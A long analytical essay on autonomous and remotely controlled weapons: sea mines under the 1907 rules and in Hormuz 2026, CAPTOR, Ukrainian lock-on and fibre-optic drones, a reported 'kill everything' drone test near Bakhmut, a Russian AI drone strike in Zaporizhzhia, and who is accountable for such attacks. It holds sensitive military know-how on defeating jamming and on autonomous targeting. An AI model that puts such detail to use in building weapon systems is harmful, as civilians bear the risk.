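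Customary law has filled some of the gaps. Chatham House's summary treats the convention as customary law that binds every state, though *Naval mines* (2017), a review in the Red Cross's law journal, notes that some scholars leave this open. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) takes several principles from the San Remo Manual, a guide to the law of war at sea, including that belligerents must keep some control over their mines or be able to make them safe if they lose control. If a mine will be out of contact, belligerents must therefore build in the safeguard before laying it.

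### How well states kept the rules

Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that mining in both world wars had amply shown the 1907 controls to be inadequate. The United States gave no warning to shipping when it mined Nicaraguan harbours in the 1980s, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice found that this broke customary law.

In the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, the problem was drifting mines that did not disarm themselves. Vernon Link, a site on the history of mine warfare, records eight drifting mines among the northern Gulf's oil fields in about two weeks. By mid-January American forces had destroyed seventeen mines, and their naval commander said some had been set adrift deliberately. The U.S. Department of Defense's 1992 *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* accused Iraq of breaking Article I by using drifting contact mines and by laying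 anchored ones with no device to neutralise them if they broke loose. The accusation came from one belligerent against another, but there were drifting mines in the Gulf.

The Strait of Hormuz has since provided a worse example. Iran reportedly mined it after Israel and the United States attacked in late February 2026. According to U.S. officials cited in Just Security's legal analysis *Mined and Blockaded* (April 2026), small, fast boats laid mines in the dark without mapping them, and some mines drifted. *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* (Chihi, 2026) cites similar reports that Iran may lack accurate records. The U.S. officials represent the other side in the war, but there is other evidence of the danger. In June, the UN's International Maritime Organization estimated that about 80 mines lay in the usual shipping lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates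 There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (2026).

Just Security argues that Iran broke its duties to take precautions, warn sailors of the danger zones and make the mines harmless. That case is stronger than one under Article I, because Just Security does not establish whether the mines that drifted had disarmed themselves. The episode also shows a weakness in treating position as a substitute for control. An anchored mine that works as the treaty requires still endangers everyone, including the navy that laid it, if nobody recorded where it is.

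A ceasefire in April did not end the danger from the mines, since no order could switch them off. On 2 December a tanker caught fire in the Strait of Hormuz after hitting one. Al-Monitor's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports the Iranian navy's explanation that the ship had entered a prohibited area with its identification and navigation systems off. The mine may have been there since the spring or been laid later.

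### CAPTOR, a mine that chose its target

A contact mine explodes when anything hits it. Bottom mines are more selective, since they respond to the magnetic, electric, acoustic or pressure signature of a passing ship. CAPTOR (short for "encapsulated torpedo"), the U.S. Navy's standard anti-submarine mine during the Cold War, was more selective still and meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system.

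VP-4 Association's *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine* describes a mine that an aircraft or submarine laid in deep water, where it anchored itself to the seabed and monitored sounds. It compared these with stored acoustic signatures and ignored surface ships and friendly submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine nearby, it released a Mk 46 torpedo without human approval, and nobody could have vetoed the launch. The torpedo then followed the submarine's sound to the hull.

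The designers limited CAPTOR to one patch of sea and one category of target, and the Navy had modified its torpedo to attack only submerged targets. If the mine misclassified a tanker as a submarine, the torpedo's restriction should still have protected the tanker. Hardly any civilians travel by submarine, so limiting the mine to submarines removed much of the need for a person to judge each target. A mine set to sink cargo ships would have to distinguish them by what they were carrying and for whom, which engine noise doesn't reveal.

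Like Patriot, CAPTOR had a weak point in its reliance on a library of stored profiles. A neutral country's submarine, or an ally's new one, might match none of the stored friendly profiles. The published description also covers only the design and gives no error rate for the classifier in a noisy sea.

The law treats this kind of mine more leniently than a crude one. CAPTOR is not a contact mine, so the 1907 rules on mines do not strictly cover it, though the rule on torpedoes that miss would apply to the weapon it releases. The Chatham House summary holds that a mine able to discriminate should attack only legitimate targets, and so need not become inactive if it breaks loose. This relies heavily on the classifier, because a mine that has drifted to another area will meet different traffic from what its programmer chose the settings for.

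Chatham House also lists mines that people can switch off and on with coded acoustic signals. A slow link can carry a short code much more easily than a picture. The code could shut down a minefield after a ceasefire if a ship could get within range and the owner knew where the mines were, but it could not stop a torpedo already on its way.

### Orca and Ghost Shark

An anchored mine stays in one place, but a large uncrewed submarine can carry weapons far from anyone who could recall it. The U.S. Navy planned one such submarine, Boeing's Orca, largely as a minelayer. Its intended loads included Hammerhead, a seabed mine with an anti-submarine torpedo, much like CAPTOR.

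Australia has described a wider role for Ghost Shark, which Anduril builds. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) announced a A$1.7 billion fleet for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and strike. Listing strike as a role does not establish who would approve an attack. Janes reported that Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, called the first prototype a "combat-ready drone" in 2024 and said it could carry weapons, but gave no further details.

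Practice is further behind. Shephard Media's *Anduril Australia shows first Ghost Shark for RAN at factory opening* reports that the first production Ghost Shark was complete less than two months after the government announced the contract. Building it that quickly is impressive, but it isn't evidence of how the vehicle would choose a target or behave out of contact.

How much losing contact matters depends on the task. In surveillance, a vehicle can lose contact for days and continue its mission or return. It may still have to classify the sounds it detects. Omeke and colleagues mention a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which thousands of floats use onboard processing to identify vessels, which saves power. If a float misidentifies a vessel, the result is a wrong report, which somebody can check before acting on it.

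Minelaying is riskier, but people can make the main decisions before departure: what kind of mine to lay, where to lay it, and how long it should stay armed. The vehicle then has to navigate accurately and record where it laid each mine. If it sinks on the way home, the record may be lost. In early December, The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Sea Drone This Week* (2026) reported U.S. Central Command's statement that it had hit another Iranian sea drone trying to lay mines. The statement comes from Iran's enemy and does not show how autonomous the drones were.

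An attack on a ship or submarine leaves the most decisions to the machine, because the target has to be identified on the spot. The argument for letting the vehicle fire without asking permission is that it may have to surface to ask, which would reveal its position and might give the target time to leave. This is a real disadvantage, but the argument is weaker than the one for a ship's automatic gun, because no crew dies if an uncrewed submarine holds its fire.

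Orders can also go out of date. A vehicle that calls in once a day could sink a ship almost a day after the vehicle's government had agreed to a ceasefire. One remedy, modelled on the 1907 negotiators' one-hour limit, is to let the authority to attack expire unless an operator renews it at each call. The vehicle could keep listening and reporting after its authority expired, and the commander would lose only the targets that passed until an operator renewed it.

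## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after jamming

When an enemy jams the radio of a small attack drone in Ukraine, the drone is usually close to the vehicle or trench it is about to hit. Many Ukrainian drones now carry a computer that can finish the attack without contact with the operator. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones began to get this equipment in large numbers in 2025, followed in 2026 by drones that attack supply lines further back. A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack afterwards.

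### How a jammer breaks the link

The typical short-range attack drone is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a quadcopter that carries up to 1.5 kg of explosive and explodes when it attacks. Its pilot wears goggles that show the drone's camera view, and steers by radio from up to 10 km away. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes six months with a Ukrainian FPV team. The drones used unencrypted analogue signals, and up to a dozen teams might compete for a few frequencies.

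A jammer broadcasts noise on the radio frequencies that link a drone to its pilot. The pilot can't steer once the noise drowns out the commands, and can't see where the drone is going if it also drowns out the video. An ordinary FPV drone can't continue the attack without its pilot and usually crashes.

Jamming tends to happen late in the flight because the jammers are near the targets. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. A drone that closes from 2 km to 200 metres therefore receives the jammer's signal 100 times more strongly, while the signal from a pilot 10 km behind hardly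 changes.

The link can also fail with no jammer nearby, because hills, trees and buildings come between the drone and the pilot as it descends. Jajcay's team sometimes dealt with this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and hoping that momentum would carry it there. Once the link failed, nobody could recall that drone either.

### From lock-on to impact

Terminal guidance replaces momentum with steering. Bondar describes how it works in the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems:

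1. Before the mission, the crew enter a PIN that unlocks the targeting function, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area, watching the video and a reading of signal quality. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
3. The pilot looks for a target and, on seeing one, locks on to it.
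4. The onboard computer takes over the steering and begins the final descent. While the link holds, the pilot can still nudge the drone, for example towards a tank's thinner armour.
5. If the link fails, the drone carries on to the target.

A rival module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs about $100 and steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot spotted a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. Some evidence that such guidance works in combat comes from a video feed that Russian forces intercepted. It shows a drone locking on, losing its signal and continuing,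 according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*.

The pilot has seen a particular truck and decided whether and when to attack it. The computer works out only how to reach it, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon system. Some newer drones also choose the target. The HX-2, a larger winged drone from the German company Helsing, comes closer to doing so. Its software can pick out a target, but the pilot has to confirm it before the drone flies on alone, as a Ukrainian crew explained in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

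The pilot can call off the attack until the link fails. But pilots expect to lose the link inside the jammed area, so they lock on before the drone enters it, and lock-on is the last moment when they can count on being able to do so. If the link then fails, the drone continues the attack by default, because crews buy the module to get past jammers. The U.S. rule on lost communications would allow this, since a person selected the target beforehand.

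### What can change in the last seconds

Locking on from further away gets the drone through a larger jammed area, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to stop it. Bondar reports that target-recognition software can lock on from about 1 km in combat and 2 km in good conditions. A loaded quadcopter flying at an assumed 100 km/h would take 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres and 72 seconds to cover 2 km. The HX-2 covers a kilometre in about 16 seconds at its top speed of 220 km/h.

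Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones. Bondar's study opens with a captured Russian who had seen only drones on the battlefield until the moment of surrender. If a truck's crew climbed out with their hands up ten seconds before impact, international humanitarian law would protect them from that moment. A pilot with a working link could steer the drone away, but a drone guided only by its tracker would keep following the truck. Recognising a surrender would be much harder than tasks these systems already fail at. The commander of the HX-2 crew told DW that the drone could not detect whether somebody had already destroyed its target.

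A civilian car may also pull up beside the truck after lock-on, and the computer has no instruction to weigh the risk to the passengers against the value of hitting the truck. The drone's accuracy offers them little protection. Bondar found that crews expected hits within a "reasonable impact radius", which is good enough for hitting a tank or a trench but not a chosen spot on it.

The computer can also lose the target, for instance when the truck drives behind trees or into smoke. Depending on its software, the drone could then fly to the truck's last position or lock onto something that looks similar, possibly an ambulance. This seems the easiest of the three problems to reduce. Software can measure how well the image still matches the original target, and the drone could dive into empty ground when the match is poor. This would lose little military advantage, since the drone would probably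 have missed anyway.

How much control the pilot gives up depends on which weapon the drone is compared with. A mortar crew cannot recall a shell and often cannot see what it will hit, so a pilot who looked at the truck 18 seconds before impact has chosen more carefully than the crew. But terminal guidance under jamming removes a real chance to stop the attack, which the pilot of an FPV drone with a working link would still have. That chance is smaller than the 18 seconds suggest, since the signal is delayed by two to three seconds, according to Bondar, and the pilot must also notice the change and react.

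A pilot with a working link can use it to spare people, but may choose not to. Russian FPV drones have hit obvious civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and a United Nations inquiry concluded that it amounts to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Institute for the Study of War notes that FPV pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, which ought to make them more careful with civilians.

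### How much it improves the hit rate

According to Bondar's figures, which are the most often quoted, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that these hit rates were correct, but this is informed opinion rather than a trial result, and some of the companies sell the equipment. In the same study, highly skilled pilots have a hit rate of 30 to 50 per cent without any guidance, so their gain would be closer to twofold than fourfold.

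Jajcay kept a count of the team's own flights, none of which, by this account, had terminal guidance. The drone reached the right target and exploded on 43 per cent of them. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent. If guidance had prevented every loss to enemy jamming, and those flights had otherwise gone like the rest, the hit rate would have been

43 ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 62 per cent

Ukrainian jammers and interference from other drones each caused about another 3 per cent of failures. Without those failures as well, the rate would have been about 68 per cent. This is near the bottom of Bondar's range for guided drones, but only about one and a half times the rate Jajcay's team achieved without guidance.

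Much of the disagreement is about how often drones succeed without guidance. Jajcay's team turned down some missions because of bad weather, faults or expected jamming. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate to between 20 and 30 per cent, not far above Bondar's figure for unguided drones. The calculation leaves out the fact that guidance can also make up for poor flying. Guidance cannot help with a dead battery, or with a warhead that fails to explode, which happened on about one flight in ten.

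Newer figures do not settle the question. The Fourth Law says that the TFL-1 makes a drone four times more likely to hit, according to Defense One's *Thanks largely to robots, Ukraine is now talking about winning* (2026), but the company makes the module. The evidence on the HX-2 is more varied:

- At the front, it hit 5 of 14 targets, or 36 per cent. Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of reporting by the German newspaper Die Welt, attributes the figure to a Ukrainian document that the German defence ministry received.
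- In a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, it hit 15 of 17, or 88 per cent, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*.
- In military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, it hit all or nearly all of its targets, according to a statement by its maker, Helsing (2026).

The contrast suggests that training-ground results are a poor guide to performance under Russian jamming. The front-line figure is also a poor measure of terminal guidance. The Defense Post cites a Bloomberg report on a German military presentation that said some HX-2s in testing lacked the terminal guidance component. The figure also rests on only fourteen attacks, which are consistent with a true hit rate anywhere between about 16 and 61 per cent. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

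A sergeant in the same unit told DW that Helsing's earlier model, the HF-1, had performed poorly at first but, after improvements, hit more than half its targets near Pokrovsk. When DW's reporter joined an HX-2 mission, the drone's motor at first failed to start, and then cloud made navigation so difficult that the crew gave up. They hit a truck on a later flight in better weather.

Terminal guidance very probably helps against jamming, since it keeps a drone on course when the jamming would otherwise bring it down. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because none of these figures comes from flying the same drones against the same jammers with and without the guidance.

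### Keeping the pilot by trailing a cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming while keeping a pilot in control. Video and commands travel through a cable thinner than fishing line, which the drone unwinds as it flies, so there is no radio link to jam. If the cable holds, the pilot can call off the attack until just before impact. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) traces their first large-scale use to August 2024, when Russia used them against the only supply road behind Ukrainian troops in Kursk.

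The cable also lets a drone land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass while a person watches through its camera. The drone then works much like a mine, except that a person looks at each vehicle before attacking it.

Most Ukrainian units use these drones at ranges of 15 to 25 km, though some teams reach 40 or 50 km, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and a kink or uneven winding can ruin it. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields* quotes the analyst Samuel Bendett warning that the extra load makes the drones larger, slower and easier to shoot down. They also can't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. Several pilots told Jajcay that they resisted using them.

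Fibre-optic drones have also become expensive. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that a 50-kilometre spool cost about $2,500 by spring 2026, up from $300, while a cheap radio-controlled FPV drone cost $350. A unit could buy about 25 guidance modules for the price of one spool.

Armies have bought fibre-optic drones in large numbers. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces received 374,000 in 2025, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026) reports that deliveries had almost matched that number again by April. In January, an officer told Ukrainska Pravda, they made up at most 15 per cent of Ukrainian drones along the front. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, which is only one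 part of the country's forces, up from about a fifth. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator estimated that 90 per cent of Russian attack drones in one combat area used fibre.

These numbers suggest that jamming does not force armies to adopt autonomy. It gives them a strong reason to stop relying on ordinary radio links, but within a few dozen kilometres they can do that and still keep a person in control until the end of the attack. The drones that allow this cost more, weigh more and are less manoeuvrable.

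The case for onboard guidance is stronger at distances beyond the reach of a control cable. Ukraine's intermediate-range drones fly 30 to 200 km and, according to RSIS (2026), use AI to home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. A human operator may still be able to stay connected to a drone at these distances. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukrainian drone forces use Starlink, a satellite network that is very hard to jam and that Russian forces have largely lost access to.

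Armies also have reason to automate because it can save labour, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) estimates that a single FPV strike takes three to six people. The standard Ukrainian pilot course lasts about five weeks, whereas Bondar found that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day. Controlling a drone through a cable prevents jamming but does not save this labour.

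### Spider's Web and other attacks deep inside Russia

On some long-range drones, the computer flies the jammed part of the route and a person steers most of the final approach. The Lyutyi, which has hit many Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself. Such drones must cross a belt of jammers about 60 km wide along the border, which they do by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. A person then steers most of the Lyutyi's final approach by hand, sometimes more than 1,250 km from the launch site, and so is in control when a civilian might appear. Ukrainian officials would not tell Bondar how the control link works.

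In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked very distant Russian air bases with small, short-range drones. It hid the drones in trucks, had the trucks driven close to the bases and launched the drones at parked bombers. Fried, in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, considers pilot-flown FPV drones central to the operation. The SBU said afterwards that it had combined manual control with onboard AI, and that some drones continued along a planned route to their assigned targets after losing their signal.

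That is the attacker's account, and it does not establish how many hits came from drones flying without an operator. If it is accurate, the planners built in a fallback much like terminal guidance, but chose the targets well before launch instead of seconds before impact. Choosing early matters less for parked bombers than for a truck on a public road, because a bomber remains a military target whether or not its crew is on board, and few civilians enter a military airfield.

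## Drones that choose the target themselves: Bakhmut 2024 and Zaporizhzhia 2026

The pilot of a lock-on drone has seen the truck it will hit, but the crew of a Harpy may never see its target. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Its crew choose an area and the types of radar to attack, then launch it without knowing exactly where the radars are, or whether there are any. The Harpy circles over the area until its receiver picks up a matching signal, then dives at the source and explodes. Drones that circle and wait like this are usually called loitering munitions. Fortune (2022) noted that the type was not new when the United States was preparing to send its own Switchblades to Ukraine.

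A Harpy's crew chooses a target category and the software picks the individual radar, which makes the Harpy an autonomous weapon system. Air-defence radars are a fairly safe category because they transmit in recognisable patterns and hardly any civilians operate them. A radar crew can also save themselves by switching the radar off, which suits the attacker nearly as well, since a silent radar cannot guide missiles. But a Harpy cannot detect that a radar stands next to a school, and its crew cannot see the target. The same company's later Harop carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can inspect the target and break off the attack.

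Ukraine and Russia have since tried drones that search with a camera for objects much more ordinary than radars.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the magazine New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier without anyone choosing the soldiers as targets. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now makes drones. He said that, in a test, a team launched ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut, where they switched to an onboard mode called "Terminator" and attacked whatever they found in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "There is no connection to the drone at all" and "Everything it sees will be killed." The drones reportedly killed at least two soldiers, and Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss site Watson, reports that they also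 destroyed a lorry. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test.

The evidence for all this is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) described the manufacturer as having "confirmed" the killings, whereas ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) treated them as the manufacturer's claim. The German broadcaster's wording is better, because Kokhanovskyy has a business interest in what drones can do and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the story. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the test in about mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. On a Ukrainian technology site, Сизов's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (2026) puts it about two years before publication, but also during Ukraine's counter-offensive, which took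 place in 2023.

The team had no video feed, so they could not watch the attacks through the drones' cameras. According to Сизов, the developers say there were dead soldiers and wrecked equipment in the area afterwards. Both armies were fighting hard over this ground, so other weapons could have caused these losses. Film from another drone overhead would be much better evidence.

The test is plausible all the same. craigssmith points out in the newsletter article *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that Ukrainian companies already had the cheap computers and small neural networks, and that the defence ministry holds more than two million hours of drone footage for training them. Whether the software could pick its own targets inside an area then depended mostly on how much commanders were willing to delegate. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has also said publicly that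 Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). There are no reports of deaths from those tests.

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Tests of such weapons are just about compatible with that position. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This cannot be literally true, because Ukrainian drones routinely lock on to a target and finish the attack under jamming.

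If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, people chose the area and the moment of launch, and software chose everyone and everything to attack inside it. The boundary of the area therefore had to limit the targets, as a radar signal does for the Harpy. As craigssmith puts it, the human decides that anything the machine identifies inside the area may be attacked. The best place for such a rule is a strip of front line that civilians have fled, but it is still dangerous there. Some of the soldiers may be medics, wounded or trying to surrender, and a mode that kills everything it sees cannot spare them, although the law protects them all.

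The short flight time helped by limiting how long the drones could search for targets, to 20 minutes if we assume that is how long a loaded quadcopter can stay up. A sea mine can stay armed for months. But a person walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.7 km in 20 minutes, so a commander who wanted to be sure that no civilian would walk into the area would have had to check a margin of that width all around it just before launch.

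The team deliberately gave up its link to these drones, so it could not recall them even without enemy jamming. Giving up the link defeats jamming and protects the pilots, whom both sides now hunt. It also means that the whole attack depends on what the drones are set to do when they receive no instructions. Nobody could have called it off after a surrender, a ceasefire or the discovery that the map was wrong.

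### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said it had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there (Шподарева, 2026, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*). When that Ukrainian news report was published the same day, two people were dead and nine injured. The death toll later rose to three.

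The attack looked like any other on the city until 24 August, when *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times article, reported that the drone had no pilot. Its sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage.

In their account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. It was a Molniya, a small winged drone that resembles a model aeroplane. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drone kept to its route by comparing landmarks with stored images of the terrain. Close to the station, its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise.

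The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had been running for safety; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

### From the wreckage to the conclusion

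The best-supported part of the account concerns the hardware. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two of the AI-equipped drones. The reporters photographed the computer inside each, and its maker, the American chip company Nvidia, confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin, a module that costs a few hundred dollars. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, though the officials say they examined it too.

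Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the best evidence of Russian trials of autonomous AI. On its own, the module seems rather weak proof, because it shows that a drone could run demanding software but not what the software was for. craigssmith says Ukrainian companies use Jetson modules in drones whose pilots still choose the target. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a Russian cruise missile.

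The missing antennas are more informative, since a drone without one cannot take orders by radio. But the Molniya could still have been flying to fixed coordinates, which also requires no antenna for an operator. A drone doing that could use terrain images to navigate too. The module was not encrypted, however, and Ukrainian officials say they could read in its code which types of target the drone was to recognise and attack. If they read it correctly, the software was choosing targets and not just flying the drone to fixed coordinates.

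Even then, the code shows only what the drone was able to attack, and the target on 6 July is inferred from it. Kramer writes that the target was "most likely propane tanks". Some later accounts are less careful. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) states without qualification that the operators programmed the drone to destroy the tanks. *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (CNN Brasil, 2026) introduced the strike as apparently the first time that AI-operated equipment had killed anyone. Bondar had made the much narrower claim that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

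Ukraine has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as frightening and new, but the Ukrainian investigators had little apparent reason to invent this finding. A strike that kills three civilians at a petrol station is damning even if a pilot controls the drone, and the officials let foreign reporters photograph the hardware. It is more likely that the investigators made an honest mistake, such as reading too much into the code or assuming that the fatal drone worked exactly like the intact ones. An outside laboratory could check for both errors if it had the modules.

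There is separate evidence that Russian developers were working on this kind of weapon. In September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic said it had blocked a small group of Russian freelancers using its model Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the onboard model could select targets, including a "person" class, and issue the command to detonate with no human involved. The developers had trained a classifier on captured footage from Ukraine to sort targets into friendly and enemy, with Russian equipment on the friendly list. They said the Russian state was funding them, but Anthropic could not verify this. Nothing connects the group with the strike in Zaporizhzhia, and its work, which began in mid-May, relied on simulations. Anthropic's report still makes the Ukrainian account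 somewhat easier to believe, because the company is outside the war.

### What a live link would have changed

The immediate cause of the three deaths was bad navigation. It isn't clear why the drone hit the building. Perhaps it had recognised the tanks and flew straight at them despite the wall in between, or perhaps its position was slightly wrong. A pilot with a video link would have had a good chance of steering round the building. But the drone would then have gone on to the propane tanks, and because people were close by, the explosion might well have killed more than three.

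The worst fault was therefore in the purpose the drones were given. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, and at military recruitment centres. A recruitment centre is arguably a military target, but a petrol station is a civilian object unless, for example, the army is using it to fuel its vehicles, and the officials described the targets at these stations as civilian. A live link would not correct such a purpose, because the pilot would have had the same orders as the software. Russian pilots with working links have attacked people they could plainly see were civilians.

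There is no sign that the drone mistook one object for another, and its software may have recognised the tanks perfectly. Kramer reports an argument that weapons ought to have AI because weapons with AI, unlike shells and unguided bombs, can make decisions before they strike. This is a reasonable argument for a weapon whose software checks for reasons not to strike, such as people next to the target. But as the Ukrainians describe it, the software in Zaporizhzhia looked for tanks, so better recognition would only have made the attack more reliable.

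The remaining concern is that nobody could abort the attack. At an assumed 100 km/h, a drone covers its last 200 metres in about 7 seconds. If the signal delay was two to three seconds, as on Ukrainian drones, a pilot would have had 4 or 5 seconds to notice the people, decide and turn away, and longer if the people were visible from further off. A pilot who wanted to spare them could therefore have done so, if there was somewhere empty to crash the drone. For the strike in Zaporizhzhia, this chance to abort is the only real loss from removing the link between pilot and drone, and it would have mattered only if the pilot, or a superior who was watching, wanted to spare the people.

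A radio link would also have helped the defenders. Ukrainian crews could have tried to jam it, and radio detectors might have given people at the station more warning. Neither defence is possible against drones that transmit nothing.

In the Zaporizhzhia attack, people decided to strike and chose the petrol station, and the software chose a spot within it, although Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "Machines are making decisions to strike." An older drone flying to fixed coordinates would have gone to the same station, with just as little chance of recall. If Kokhanovskyy's story is true, the drones near Bakhmut had far more latitude, because software decided which people would die. That test is the better example of a machine choosing its victims, but it has had less attention than the Zaporizhzhia strike, presumably because its victims were soldiers.

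### Who answers for an attack that nobody watched

In 2013 Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied to critics of autonomous weapons in the Harvard National Security Journal. He argued that people who deploy such a weapon remain answerable for what it does, because they decide how to program it, where to send it and what precautions to take. On this view, a commander who should have known better cannot blame the machine, and it makes little difference whether anyone was watching when it attacked, because the conduct that matters came before the launch.

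León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, thinks this no longer holds once a drone is out of contact, because international criminal law requires intent, which is hard to establish when nobody made or saw the choice. Of the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, Castellanos-Jankiewicz says, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." The software had learned what such a target looks like, but nobody had shown it the actual one. After a strike behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to find out what the drone saw. A commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably in those conditions is therefore unlikely to face prosecution.

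Zaporizhzhia is a poor example for this argument. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime, and a prosecutor does not have to show that the attacker had a particular victim in mind. If the operators knew that the petrol station was civilian and sent an armed drone to it, they intended the attack, even if the software selected which tank to hit. Under the statute, a person also intends a result if they know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. It would be hard for the operators to claim that they expected nobody to be near propane tanks in a city on a weekday morning.

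The argument is much stronger for a test like the one near Bakhmut. Suppose commanders had good reason to think that only enemy soldiers were in the area, and one of the drones killed a medic. They did not intend to kill one, and they may not have known one was there. Schmitt could reply that launching a weapon that kills everything it sees is itself reckless, and perhaps an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. That seems right for a mode as crude as the one Kokhanovskyy describes, but it would be harder to argue for a drone that had passed its tests and recognised medics correctly 99 times in 100. Somebody would still have to answer for the hundredth case, and it is not obvious that any individual would have committed a crime.

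Small Wars Journal warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators still had evidence because the module held the terrain images and the code. These show what people decided before launch, and Schmitt considers those the decisions that matter. But investigators were lucky that the developers had left the module unencrypted, and the developers will probably not do so again.

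Putting a person in the loop also does not necessarily settle who is responsible, because a frightened person with a minute to decide can be as hard to blame as a machine. The Patriot crew who destroyed the British Tornado in 2003 fired the missile themselves, and U.S. Central Command found no negligence.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that would impose enforceable duties on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. The duties on states could build on existing law, which already requires states to pay compensation, where the case demands it, for violations by their armed forces, even if no individual is found guilty. But enforcement depends on the state accepting a judgment against it, which Russia is unlikely to do.

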